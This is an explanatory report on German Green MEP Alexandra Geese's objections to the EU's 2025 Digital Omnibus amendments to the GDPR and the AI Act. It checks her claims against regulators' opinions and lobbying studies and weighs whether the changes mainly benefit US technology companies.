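# Alexandra Geese's opposition to the EU Digital Omnibus

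## What is the Digital Omnibus, and who is Alexandra Geese?

The Digital Omnibus is a package of two bills that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 19 November 2025. In EU usage, an omnibus is a single bill that changes several existing laws at once, as MacCarthy and Propp explain in *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation* (2025). The data omnibus amends the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and several other laws on data, cookies and cybersecurity. The AI omnibus amends the AI Act.

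Alexandra Geese, a German Green member of the European Parliament, opposed the package the same day in a press release, warning that simplification must not become a "back door for deregulation benefiting Big Tech" (Geese, 2025). The Commission rejects that description. A year later, Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the GDPR, was still telling a privacy conference that simplification "does not mean deregulation", as Duball reported in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (2026).

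### The GDPR and the AI Act

The GDPR has been the EU's main law on personal data since 2018. Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a name and sometimes a customer number or an online identifier. Any organisation that collects or uses such data needs one of six legal grounds, must tell people what it does with the data, and must let them see it, correct it and in many cases have it deleted. The GDPR bans collecting or using sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or political opinions, unless an exception applies.

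Consent is the best known of the six grounds, but legitimate interest, in Article 6(1)(f), is the most flexible. It lets a company use personal data without consent if the company needs the data to pursue a lawful interest and the person's interests and rights do not outweigh that interest. A standard example is a bank that scans payments for fraud. The company first weighs the interests itself, and people can object afterwards. This matters for AI because a developer that trains a model on text from millions of people can hardly ask each of them for consent.

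The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and requires disclosure for uses such as chatbots and AI-generated images. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, have separate duties. Parts of the Act start to apply on different dates.

Most of the Act's detailed duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those whose use can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III lists areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, biometrics and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must assess its risks, check the training data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Because the category depends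 on the use, a language model that is not high-risk when it drafts holiday greetings can be high-risk in a tool that ranks job applicants.

### The package and the Commission's reasons for it

The data omnibus is much broader than the AI omnibus. It amends seven laws and repeals four, according to its official title in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), while the AI omnibus amends two. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* outlines the data bill, and the table covers both bills.

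| Bill | Law | Subject | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data omnibus | GDPR | Personal data | Narrower definition of personal data; legitimate interest as a ground for AI; lighter breach reporting |
| Data omnibus | ePrivacy Directive | Cookies and other access to people's devices | Cookie rules for personal data move to the GDPR |
| Data omnibus | Data Act | Data from connected products; switching between cloud providers | Becomes the single law on data sharing |
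| Data omnibus | Data Governance Act, Open Data Directive, Free Flow of Non-Personal Data Regulation | Data intermediaries, public-sector data, data storage across borders | Repeal, with their provisions merged into the Data Act |
| Data omnibus | Platform-to-Business Regulation | Fair treatment of traders on online platforms | Repeal, with some provisions surviving for a time |
| Data omnibus | NIS2 and Critical Entities Resilience Directives | Cybersecurity and the resilience of essential services | One entry point for incident reports |
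| Data omnibus | Regulations 2018/1724 and 2018/1725 | EU portal for public services; data protection in EU institutions | Accompanying changes |
| AI omnibus | AI Act | AI systems and models | Later start for high-risk rules; fewer duties for companies; more supervision by the Commission's AI Office |
| AI omnibus | Regulation 2018/1139 | Civil aviation | Minor changes to fit the AI Act |

The Commission's case starts from the Draghi report, a study of European competitiveness that it commissioned from Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. Draghi argued that an excessive regulatory burden can put EU companies at a disadvantage against other blocs. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a research briefing for Parliament, quotes this passage as background to the bill. The Commission aims to cut the administrative burden by 2030, by 25 percent for companies in general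 and 35 percent for small and medium-sized ones. In 2025 it proposed ten omnibus packages to meet these targets (Jacques Delors Centre, *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction*, 2026). The digital package was the seventh.

On 21 November 2025, Commission officials presented the Digital Omnibus to delegations from the member states. In their slides, included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), they promised businesses €5 billion in administrative savings by 2029. According to the slides, a cookie banner costs a business €400 per website per year, and a single entry point for incident reports would save about €41.5 million a year. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* breaks the total down into at least €1 billion a year and another €1 billion in one-off savings. Over three years that adds up to €4 billion, so reaching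 €5 billion would require annual savings above the minimum.

The Commission estimated that the AI omnibus alone would save up to €429.5 million a year. Niestadt reports that more than half of this, €222.75 million, would come from ending companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. The Jacques Delors Centre objects that the Commission counted no costs, such as more expensive enforcement or adapting to new rules.

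The argument about timing is stronger. The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies normally show that they comply by following harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The standards were late, and so were some of the national authorities meant to supervise the rules. Companies would have had legal duties without an agreed way to show that they had met them. The Commission therefore proposed to make the start date depend on when the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The EU's data protection authorities, who opposed several other parts of the AI omnibus, supported the general aim of fixing such problems.

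The GDPR had no comparable deadline. The officials told the delegations that stakeholders considered the regulation balanced and that there was "no call for a general reopening of the GDPR", only for targeted amendments. They presented the changes as clarifications that reflect recent court judgments and would also help "the development of European AI". The Commission regarded the amendments in both bills as technical, so it did not carry out a full impact assessment for either. The Jacques Delors Centre considers that a mistake because it sees a narrower definition of personal data as a substantive change.

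Some critics also doubt that these were the real reasons. A week before publication, after drafts had leaked, Geese's group in Parliament, the Greens/EFA, wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The letter, *Safeguard strong rules for European tech sovereignty* (2025), blamed pressure from big tech, US lobbying and some member states. MacCarthy and Propp disagree, concluding that the omnibus came mostly from European fears about innovation. They point out that the package left alone the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the two EU laws the Trump administration was most likely to target, and that within weeks the Commission fined the platform X €120 million and opened investigations of Meta and Google. This is good evidence against pressure from Washington, but weaker evidence against company lobbying, which could shape an amendment to the GDPR without touching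 either of those two laws.

### How the bills become law

The Commission proposes EU laws, and Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, decide on them as equals. In Parliament, one or more committees take charge of a bill. Each lead committee appoints a rapporteur, who drafts its position and leads the negotiations. The other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs, who follow the bill and negotiate for their group. After the committees vote, the full Parliament can confirm or change the result, which becomes Parliament's negotiating mandate.

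The Council settles its own mandate. Its negotiators then meet Parliament's in trilogues, with the Commission taking part, to agree on a common text. Parliament and the Council must formally adopt that text before it can become law, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* notes of the AI omnibus.

That bill went through quickly. The lead committees were Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), with Arba Kokalari of the centre-right EPP and Michael McNamara of the liberal Renew group as rapporteurs. The Council agreed its mandate on 13 March 2026 and Parliament agreed its own on 26 March. They reached a trilogue deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July (MediaLaws, *Digital Omnibus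 Legislative Tracker*, 2026), nine days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

The data omnibus has moved much more slowly. LIBE shares it with the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE). The rapporteurs are Marina Kaljurand of the centre-left S&D group for LIBE and Aura Salla of the EPP for ITRE. Salla's appointment became public only on 11 February 2026, as Engelbrecht-Bogdanov notes in *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* (2026). Rudl reported in *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that the member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. In November, the bill was still in committee in Parliament.

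### Geese's career and her role on the two bills

Geese grew up in Bonn, lived in Italy for 22 years and worked as a conference interpreter until she won a seat in the European Parliament in 2019, according to *Vitae*, the biography on her website. In her first term she became known for her work on the Digital Services Act, the EU law on the responsibilities of online platforms. She was the Greens/EFA shadow rapporteur for the act, according to her speaker profile for the media conference Medientage. She also coordinated her group's work in a special committee on artificial intelligence, according to EIGE, the EU's gender equality agency.

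Her committee seats have since changed. In spring 2026, the European Parliament's *Alexandra Geese* page listed her as a full member of ITRE, the women's rights committee, the special committee on the European Democracy Shield (the EU's plan against foreign interference) and the delegation for relations with the United States. She is now a substitute in IMCO, where she had been a full member.

Her main theme this term is digital sovereignty, Europe's ability to run its digital infrastructure without depending on foreign companies or states. According to another speaker profile, Tech Europe's *Alexandra Geese*, she co-founded EuroStack, an initiative for European alternatives to US technology, and tops Politico's "10 to Watch" list for 2026. She was her group's shadow rapporteur on an ITRE report on technological sovereignty. When the committee adopted it in June 2025, she complained of Europe's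 reliance on "digital infrastructures we neither build nor control" in the Greens/EFA's *Quote from MEP Alexandra Geese* (2025).

No available list of negotiators shows Geese with a formal role on either omnibus bill. In early 2026, Stieffatre's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament* named Kim van Sparrentak as Greens/EFA shadow rapporteur for the AI omnibus in IMCO, and Markéta Gregorová for both bills in LIBE. Damian Boeselager took the data omnibus in ITRE, Geese's own committee, and listed himself as shadow rapporteur in his *Declaration on awareness of conflicts of interest* (2026). A fourth Green, David Cormand, followed the data omnibus for a committee that only gives an opinion, according to MP of the Week's *David Cormand* (2026), an unofficial compilation of Parliament's records.

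The November 2025 letter already reflected this division of labour. Van Sparrentak signed it as shadow rapporteur for the AI Act, Gregorová as rapporteur for a law on GDPR procedures, and Boeselager as shadow rapporteur for the Data Act. Geese signed as co-chair of the group's digital steering group, a post she shared with Sergey Lagodinsky.

Geese speaks on the omnibus as one of her group's leading voices on digital policy, while colleagues negotiate the text line by line. She can vote on the data omnibus and table amendments to it in the ITRE committee. On the AI omnibus, she was only a substitute member of the IMCO committee, so she could vote there only when a full member from her group was absent.

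### What she thought before the omnibus

Seven months before the package appeared, Geese gave the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung an interview, *3 Questions on the "AI Continent Action Plan" to Alexandra Geese MEP* (2025), about the Commission's programme for investment in AI infrastructure. The foundation, which is close to the German Greens, asked friendly questions, and the GDPR did not come up.

Geese called the AI Act an important milestone and criticised "the current tendency to water it down". She also said that European companies must be able to implement it easily, but did not say which provisions she would make easier. Both her opposition to loosening the Act and her acceptance that companies need some help with it predate the omnibus.

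Her explanation for Europe's weakness in technology differs from the one the Commission based the omnibus on. She said the "real reason" for the lag was that European investors had long avoided digital start-ups and growing companies, which then moved to the United States to raise money. She gave no figures for this. She proposed a European capital markets union, a push for European technology through EuroStack, and regulation of online advertising, where European companies' money now goes mainly to Google and Meta and helps pay for their AI.

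Geese strongly supported a network of supercomputers and AI "gigafactories". She argued that a public European network was a good place to start, since no single European company could compete with US or Chinese ones. She preferred smaller models for fields such as health care or particular industries to a race for scale, partly because of the energy large models consume. She criticised the action plan because the Commission had not clearly said that European companies should build the data centres. She said US companies were pushing their government to threaten Europe with tariffs over fines for breaking European law, and could not be trusted to respect Europe's sustainability rules either.

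## Which changes does Geese object to, and does she describe them accurately?

Geese set out her objections in two texts. Her press release of 19 November 2025 lists six proposals "of major concern", two on data protection and four on AI. The newsletter she sent two days later, *Why this was a good AND bad week for digital sovereignty* (Geese, 2025), gives AI training as its only example.

Geese mostly points to real changes in the data omnibus, but she makes one serious error, about the right to object. Her list for the AI omnibus is less reliable, since she presents two of its four items as new when the AI Act already allowed them.

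Joint opinions from two independent bodies provide a check on her reading. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. They adopted their opinion on the AI omnibus in January 2026 and their opinion on the data omnibus in February.

### AI training and the right to object

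The GDPR has no special rule for AI training. In December 2024 the EDPB confirmed that developers can rely on legitimate interest in some cases. The Commission proposed to write this into the GDPR as Article 88c. A company could develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, unless another law requires consent or the person's interests outweigh the company's. The company would have to keep the data to a minimum, tell people more about what it does, and give them an "unconditional right to object".

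Geese told readers of her newsletter that users had so far been able to object to AI training, and added, "The EU Commission wants to remove this option." This is wrong, because the second paragraph of the proposed Article 88c gives users an unconditional right to object. EDRi's *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026) reproduces the text beside the current law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposes most of the data omnibus, so it had no reason to make the proposal look better than it is.

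On paper, the right to object would even become stronger. Under Article 21(1) of the current GDPR, people who object must give reasons from their own situation, and the company can refuse if it shows compelling grounds. An unconditional right would remove both conditions. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026), the authorities welcomed the unconditional right and asked lawmakers to state explicitly that it goes beyond Article 21(1).

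Legitimate interest removes the need for consent but still allows people to object, and Geese may have confused the two. She distinguishes them in her press release, where she warns that companies could train on what people type into a chatbot "even if the user has not given consent". She adds that "some safeguards" remain, though they may not be effective. This acknowledgement is hard to reconcile with her claim, in the same paragraph, that the Commission is legalising "uncontrolled commercial exploitation".

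A better objection, which EDRi (2026) makes in a position paper, is that Article 88c risks making the right to object ineffective in practice. People whose old forum posts end up in a training set may never find out, and so never object. The EDPB and EDPS point out that removing someone's data from a trained model can be technically difficult, so they want companies to inform people early enough to object before training, where possible. The Commission proposes only "enhanced transparency", which its text doesn't define. The text also apparently contains a mistake, since it requires companies to protect against the "non-disclosure" of personal data left in a model, when the Commission must mean disclosure.

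Lawyers and regulators disagree about how much Article 88c would change. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, makes the best case for the article, arguing that it removes legal uncertainty that has held back AI development in Europe. The EDPB and EDPS consider the article unnecessary because, in their view, saying that companies "may" rely on legitimate interest adds nothing to what the EDPB had already said.

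If the authorities are right, Geese exaggerates when she says that the Commission "legalises" such training. But an article can change how companies read the law even if it adds no new permission. EDRi fears that companies will treat Article 88c as a presumption that they meet the conditions for legitimate interest. *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Arendt, gives some reason to take this seriously. It says that developing and operating AI "qualifies as a legitimate interest", which is firmer than the Commission's "may". *The Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, is more careful and stresses that the necessity test and the right to object still apply.

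### The definition of personal data

Geese's strongest objection is to the narrower definition of personal data. The GDPR applies only to personal data, so people would lose all their GDPR rights over any data the new definition excludes.

Under the current Article 4(1), data counts as personal even if the person can be identified only indirectly. Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage in the same law, companies should consider all the means that they or someone else could reasonably be expected to use to identify the person. One of these is "singling out", which means picking one person out of a group, even without a name.

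The Commission proposed adding three sentences. Under the first two, whether information is personal depends on who holds it, and it is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person with the means it is reasonably likely to use. The third adds that such information does not become personal for that organisation "merely because a potential subsequent recipient has means reasonably likely to be used" for identification.

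The Commission says that it is only codifying a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice of 4 September 2025, *EDPS v SRB*. The case concerned comments that an EU banking authority had passed to a consultancy under codes instead of names. Agence Europe's *European Commission amends GDPR to authorise wider use of personal data* reports that the Court confirmed that such coding, or pseudonymisation, can make data less personal. The judgment gives some support to the first two sentences of the Commission's text, but the EDPB and EDPS say that it does not support the third. The Court also held that when a company passes data to a recipient who can identify people, the data are personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the company.

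Geese says the change would make it much easier for companies to build detailed profiles and share them under fake identifiers such as user IDs, if the company sharing them "cannot directly match those IDs to real names". She is right that this would become easier, but "directly" is too loose, because a company that could realistically work out the names by combining data would still have to follow the GDPR.

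The change would matter, for example, when a data broker collects location records from phone apps and sells them to an analytics firm that has no realistic way to name the phones' owners. Each record consists of a device ID, a time and a set of coordinates.

- **Today**, the broker's records are very likely personal data, since Article 4(1) expressly mentions location data and online identifiers. The broker needs a legal ground to sell them. The firm's position is open to argument: it cannot name anyone, but it can single out each phone and follow it.
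- **Under the proposal**, the firm has a much better case that the GDPR does not apply to it. It could then keep a profile of each device without a legal ground, and the owners could not demand to see or delete it.
- **If the firm resells the records** to an insurer whose customer list contains the same device IDs, the insurer can name the owners. On the authorities' reading of the Court, the records are then personal data for both companies. Under the proposed third sentence, they are personal data only for the insurer.

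The broker itself would find it harder to escape the GDPR under the new wording. Two weeks before the Commission published the package, netzpolitik.org, Bayerischer Rundfunk and other media reported on 278 million location records from phones in Belgium, which they had obtained as a free sample from the data trade. The records in these "Databroker Files" contained no names, but the journalists used the movements to identify people who worked for the EU. Knowing where a phone is at night and during the working day is often enough to identify its owner. If reporters can identify people from these records, a broker with the same records has the means to do so too, so the GDPR should still apply to it.

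The broker could answer that it has no reason to use those means, or it could arrange its business so that it lacks them. The EDPB and EDPS warn that companies could do this by artificially outsourcing certain activities to separate the data from the means of identifying people.

Geese adds that companies don't need names or birth dates to target people with ads. The authorities similarly criticise the Commission for overlooking singling out, which they consider particularly relevant to online advertising. An advertiser that recognises a phone and knows how it is used can target its owner without learning who that is.

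The best defence of the change is that it helps companies that really cannot identify the people in their data. Anna Flanagan of the law firm Pinsent Masons said it could spare them from full GDPR obligations "without compromising privacy where identification risk is genuinely low". This makes sense for a laboratory that receives coded hospital samples and has no access to the key. But the first two sentences of the change would be enough to help the laboratory, and the third mainly helps companies that pass data on to someone who can identify people.

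The authorities want lawmakers to drop all three sentences and leave the matter to EDPB guidance. In their press release (EDPB and EDPS, 2026), EDPB chair Anu Talus said the changes "risk significantly weakening individual data protection". The authorities also want lawmakers to delete the proposed Article 41a, which would let the Commission set criteria for when coded data stop being personal. Geese does not mention that article, although it would give the Commission influence over the GDPR's scope.

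### Sensitive data in AI systems

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of sensitive data. This is a problem for developers who train models on large amounts of text, because such text always contains some sensitive data.

The Commission proposed a new exception for developing and operating AI. Companies must first try to avoid collecting sensitive data. They must remove any they find in their training or test data, unless removal would take disproportionate effort. In that case, they must keep the data from shaping the system's outputs or reaching third parties.

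Geese called the proposed exception "a dangerous step backward" that "effectively legitimises" aiming ads at people who search for medical help. The exception does not do that, because a company that chooses ads by people's health searches uses health data on purpose. The EDPB and EDPS read the exception as covering only sensitive data included by accident, so a company that needs such data would have to find another exception. The new definition of personal data is more likely to cause the harm she describes. Under it, Article 9 would not apply to an advertising firm that held health profiles under device IDs and could not identify the people behind them.

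Her warning about chatbots is better supported. She says companies could train models on sensitive information that users type in, and the Commission's draft could be read that way. The proposed exception covers the "development and operation" of AI, while the recital that explains it mentions only development. The EDPB and EDPS argue that the exception should not extend to what people type into a chatbot, and they asked lawmakers to make the scope clear.

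Still, the authorities "generally welcome" the aim of the exception, which Geese rejects outright. They accept that developers cannot always keep sensitive data out, and want the law to limit the exception expressly to "incidental and residual" data. They also want companies to document their efforts to delete it. EDRi would allow companies to keep such data only if removal is technically impossible. That is a strict condition for a model trained on billions of pages, and the authorities' version seems more workable.

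### The changes to the AI Act

The other four objections concern the AI omnibus. The table compares the AI Act of 2024 with the Commission's proposal. Small mid-caps are companies that have outgrown the EU definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) but have fewer than 750 employees and, according to Arendt, less than €150 million in turnover.

| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | Commission proposal |
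|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III; 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I | 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready; at the latest 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Only providers of high-risk systems, where strictly necessary | Also companies that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of all other AI |
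| Testing in real-world conditions | Annex III systems | Also Annex I products, some of them only under voluntary agreements between member states and the Commission |
| Smaller firms | Simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines for SMEs | The same for small mid-caps; simpler quality management for all SMEs, not only the smallest |

Geese's "delay of 16 months" is the correct maximum for Annex III uses such as recruitment, but the maximum for Annex I products is 12 months. She blames the delay on "pressure from a small set of industry interests" and does not mention the best argument for it, which is that the standards are late.

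She also misses a stronger argument against the delay: besides postponing protection, it increases the number of systems that escape the rules until someone redesigns them. A company that sells a high-risk system before the rules start to apply can go on selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool that first went on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years.

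On bias correction, Geese objects to "the use of very intimate, sensitive data for high-risk AI-systems", which Article 10(5) of the AI Act already allowed. *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), by the Irish law firm William Fry, compares that article with the proposed Article 4a, which mainly extends the permission to AI that is not high-risk. The Commission has a sensible reason for the extension. The developer of a speech recognition app, for instance, can hardly measure whether it works worse for some ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which group.

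Geese fears a "wildcard" for AI systems, but a company may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, will not work. It may not pass the data on, must delete it once it has corrected the bias, and must record why it needed the data. She has a point about transparency, because these records stay inside the company unless an authority asks for them. The drafting is also poor. The paragraph that extends the rule to other AI refers to safeguards "set out in this paragraph", but those safeguards are in the previous paragraph.

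The EDPB and EDPS criticised the extension more precisely than Geese did. Pingen, in *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*, calls it a central concern of their January opinion. Current law requires strict necessity, but the Commission wrote only "necessary". According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the authorities wanted to keep the strict test and allow such use only where the bias could do sufficiently serious harm. In their press release on the AI omnibus (EDPB and EDPS, 2026), they did not ask lawmakers to drop the extension altogether.

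Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* notes that the AI Act already allowed real-world testing for Annex III systems, and that the omnibus extends it to products such as medical devices. Geese says that testing may violate people's rights "without consequences". But Article 60 of the AI Act requires an approved plan and, as a rule, participants' informed consent, and it leaves the company liable for damage. Geese could fairly question whether authorities will enforce these conditions, but she does not.

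Geese's word "exemptions" is mostly wrong for smaller firms, which would fill in a shorter form and run a simpler quality system but would still have to meet the "level of protection required" of everyone else. Her principle is sound, though, because a faulty hiring tool harms applicants just as much if a company with 300 employees made it. The Commission argues from costs and does not address this point. But Parliament and the Council accepted lighter paperwork for SMEs in 2024, so the "rigorous standards that the co-legislators agreed", which she wants to keep, already included some relief.

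Her list omits two changes that deserve at least as much attention as the testing rules. Under the AI Act, a company that decides its Annex III system is not high-risk must register it in an EU database. The Commission wanted to end this duty and require the company only to keep its reasoning on file for the authorities, which would make it harder for outsiders to see which companies had declared themselves exempt. In the data omnibus, the Commission wanted to let companies refuse or charge for a person's request for a copy of their data if the person abuses this right for purposes "other than the protection of their data". The EDPB and EDPS object that the EU's Court of Justice has expressly allowed people to make such requests for other reasons.

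### The cookie proposal she welcomed

Geese welcomed the Commission's plan to replace "intrusive cookie banners" with browser privacy signals or a one-click solution, and noted that Parliament had repeatedly called for this.

The ePrivacy Directive, an older law on electronic communications, requires websites to ask before they store most cookies on a device. The Commission wanted to move the part of this rule that covers personal data into the GDPR, as Articles 88a and 88b. Websites would still need consent, except for a few purposes such as security or counting their own visitors. People could refuse with a single click, and the website could not ask again for the same purpose for at least six months. Later, people could set their choice once in the browser, which would pass it on to each website, and the website would have to respect it.

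However, the signals may not replace banners quickly or completely. Websites would have two years to prepare for them, and browser makers would have four. Media services would not have to accept them, so banners could remain on news sites.

The EDPB and EDPS strongly support the aim of reducing cookie banners, but worry about splitting the rules between two laws. EDRi likes the signals too, but wants the law itself to define what they mean, while the Commission would leave much of this to later technical standards. EDRi also wants to keep the rules on access to people's devices in the ePrivacy Directive. Geese asked for additions: lawmakers should confirm that consent obtained through manipulative design or hidden tracking is invalid, and data protection authorities should get the resources they need.

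## Would the omnibus mainly benefit US technology companies?

Parts of the omnibus probably would. Geese's claim is most convincing for AI training on personal data and least convincing for the AI omnibus, which also helps many European manufacturers. The Commission did not analyse how European and US companies would share the gains, so both sides argue mostly from incentives and lobbying records.

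### Geese's argument

Geese writes in her newsletter that, based on her conversations with the European digital industry, its main problem is "a lack of investment" and of long-term planning security, rather than data protection or other European rules. She argues that looser rules would therefore do little for European companies, while foreign ones could extract data from Europe "even more easily". She concludes that the omnibus "primarily benefits the US and Chinese tech giants". In her press release she calls it "deregulation that rewards Big Tech and erodes our digital sovereignty". The phrase "a gift to U.S. Big Tech" comes from Max Schrems, the founder of the privacy group noyb, and does not appear in either of her texts.

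Geese doesn't explain why the tech giants would gain more than European companies from rules that would be the same for everyone. The usual reason is that permission to use data is worth most to the companies that already have the most data. She gives no evidence about Chinese companies, and the debate has been almost entirely about US ones.

### Is investment a bigger problem than regulation?

Mario Mariniello of Bruegel, a Brussels economic think tank, largely agrees with her about the cause of Europe's weakness. In *The European Commission's Digital Omnibus could increase risks, not growth* (2025), written six days before the Commission published the package, he says companies see uncertainty, missing skills, access to finance and national fragmentation as bigger barriers to investment than EU rules. European AI start-ups raised $12.8 billion in 2024, compared with $80.8 billion for US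 ones, according to his policy brief *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025).

Draghi gives a different account from Geese of what European companies want. He has said that a "radical simplification of GDPR" is one of their clearest demands, and that the law makes them pay about a fifth more for data than their American competitors. Mariniello replies that this higher cost is intended, because the GDPR requires companies to collect only the data they need. That is a good answer to the charge that the law is inefficient, but European companies still pay the cost.

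Investment also depends partly on regulation. In *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2025), Bertin Martens, also of Bruegel, cites research which found that the GDPR reduced investment in digital services in the EU. He adds that the 27 national data protection authorities interpreted the rules on AI training differently, which delayed several advanced AI models in Europe by nearly a year. If he is right, a clear rule on training would give companies some of the certainty for planning that Geese says they lack.

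### Do looser data rules favour the largest companies?

Suppose that Meta and a small French start-up both want to train a language model, and that the proposed Article 88c lets both rely on legitimate interest. Meta can use years of posts from its own platforms. The start-up can use only data it buys or collects from the public web, and platforms can block its collection tools. The permission is therefore worth more to Meta. But Meta can afford lawyers to deal with an unclear law, so the start-up may gain more from a clear one.

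Mariniello thinks the main beneficiaries "might be large US tech firms", which already have a strong hold over European users. He points out that competitiveness is relative, so European companies could improve and still fall further behind. Dachwitz draws a similar conclusion about AI training in *Datenschützer warnen vor Pauschalerlaubnis für KI-Training* (2026), an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org on noyb's warnings.

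Martens offers the best argument on the other side, citing research that found the GDPR helped to concentrate user data in big technology companies at the expense of smaller ones. He calls the change on AI training "overdue" and expects it to help small language communities most, since they have too little text to train models on. However, loosening the GDPR would not necessarily reverse the concentration of data, because the large companies would keep what they have already gathered and could do more with it.

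In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026), Robin Berjon, a technologist who has worked in digital policy and business, reviews the data omnibus provision by provision. He approves of Articles 88a and 88b, the new rules on cookies and browser signals. He argues that they would simplify compliance for online services and improve the economics of businesses that depend on advertising, especially the media.

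He rejects the narrower definition of personal data, the two AI exceptions, the limits on people's access to their data and the broad new definition of scientific research. He thinks these changes would save most European businesses little and create new legal uncertainty, which large companies can handle better than small ones. He also thinks they would steer data towards incumbents, which he describes as "predominantly non-European monopolies".

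Berjon and Martens disagree about whether Article 88c would make the law clearer. The article leaves key terms such as "enhanced transparency" undefined, which supports Berjon's doubts. CERRE supports the article but warns that some of the reforms risk strengthening large incumbents, which would partly cancel the benefit.

The new definition of personal data may benefit the largest technology companies less than their critics assume, because it helps companies that cannot identify the people in their data. Google and Meta would struggle to claim this for much of their data, since millions of their users log in under their own names. Data brokers and smaller advertising firms could claim it more easily. The largest companies might still gain indirectly, by buying data that had become easier to trade.

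Geese's claim is weakest for the AI omnibus. Martens notes that the delay of the high-risk rules does not affect general-purpose models unless someone uses them in a high-risk area. The delay therefore mainly helps companies, many of them European, that sell products such as recruitment software, medical devices and machinery. The relief for small mid-caps is capped at 750 employees, far fewer than any technology giant has.

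### The lobbying studies

In January 2026, two campaign groups that monitor corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, published *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back*, which compares the Commission's text with technology companies' demands. Most of the demands come from responses to the Commission's public consultation and from lobbying papers. Dot Europe, DigitalEurope and CCIA, which appear in the table, are trade associations whose members include large US technology companies.

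| Subject | Demand | Commission proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Public registration of AI systems that a company considers not high-risk | Dot Europe: no registration if the provider gives concrete reasons | No registration; the provider keeps its reasons on file |
| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Google: allow it for all AI systems and general-purpose models | Allowed for AI that is not high-risk too |
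| Start of the high-risk rules | CCIA and DigitalEurope: at least 12 months after standards or, for CCIA, other guidance | 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirms that support is ready, with fixed latest dates |
| People's requests for a copy of their data | Google: companies may refuse if answering takes disproportionate effort | Companies may refuse if the person abuses the right for purposes other than data protection |

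The omnibus closely matches the industry's requests on registration and bias correction. On the start date, the industry got less than it wanted, because the rules would apply by fixed final dates even without standards. The match on data requests is weak. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse requests because of the effort involved, while the Commission based refusal on the person's motive. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl themselves report that the German government had lobbied for that change, though they argue that technology companies were behind it.

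The two groups also concede that insurers, rather than technology companies, seem to have been decisive in loosening the rules on fully automated decisions. In *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), The Good Lobby, another campaign group, counts seven of the eight changes in the study as close matches.

That number is weaker evidence than it appears. The study starts with changes the Commission proposed and then looks for companies that wanted them, so it leaves out the demands that failed. For example, CCIA wanted the Commission to raise the computing threshold above which the AI Act treats a model as a systemic risk, but did not get it. Some of the changes also have other plausible causes, such as the late standards or the Court's judgment on coded data. A company can also ask for a change that helps its European competitors just as much.

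The study uses DIGITALEUROPE's demands as evidence of what big technology companies want, but DIGITALEUROPE (2026) objects that it does not speak mainly for them. It says they are a small part of its membership, which includes 43 national associations and 120 companies in fields such as manufacturing, health care and energy, each with one vote. However, it does not dispute the quotations. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond when the Business and Human Rights Centre, a non-profit that tracks companies' conduct, invited them to comment.

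The October 2026 follow-up, *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* by Felix Duffy and Bram Vranken, has more direct evidence. It quotes an unpublished email that Martin Ruby, Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries, sent to a Danish official in March 2026. Ruby had heard that the Council, then under Cyprus's presidency, was withdrawing some of the Commission's proposals, and asked for time to discuss it.

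The email suggests that Meta wanted to keep at least some of those proposals. That is better evidence of who would benefit than similar wording is, but it does not show that Meta changed the result. Duffy and Vranken report that the Council later restored many of the proposals under Ireland's presidency, with German support. They see this as the success of a massive lobbying campaign. But both governments may have had their own reasons, and Germany had pushed for changes to the GDPR before the Commission published its bill.

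### The Commission and business groups

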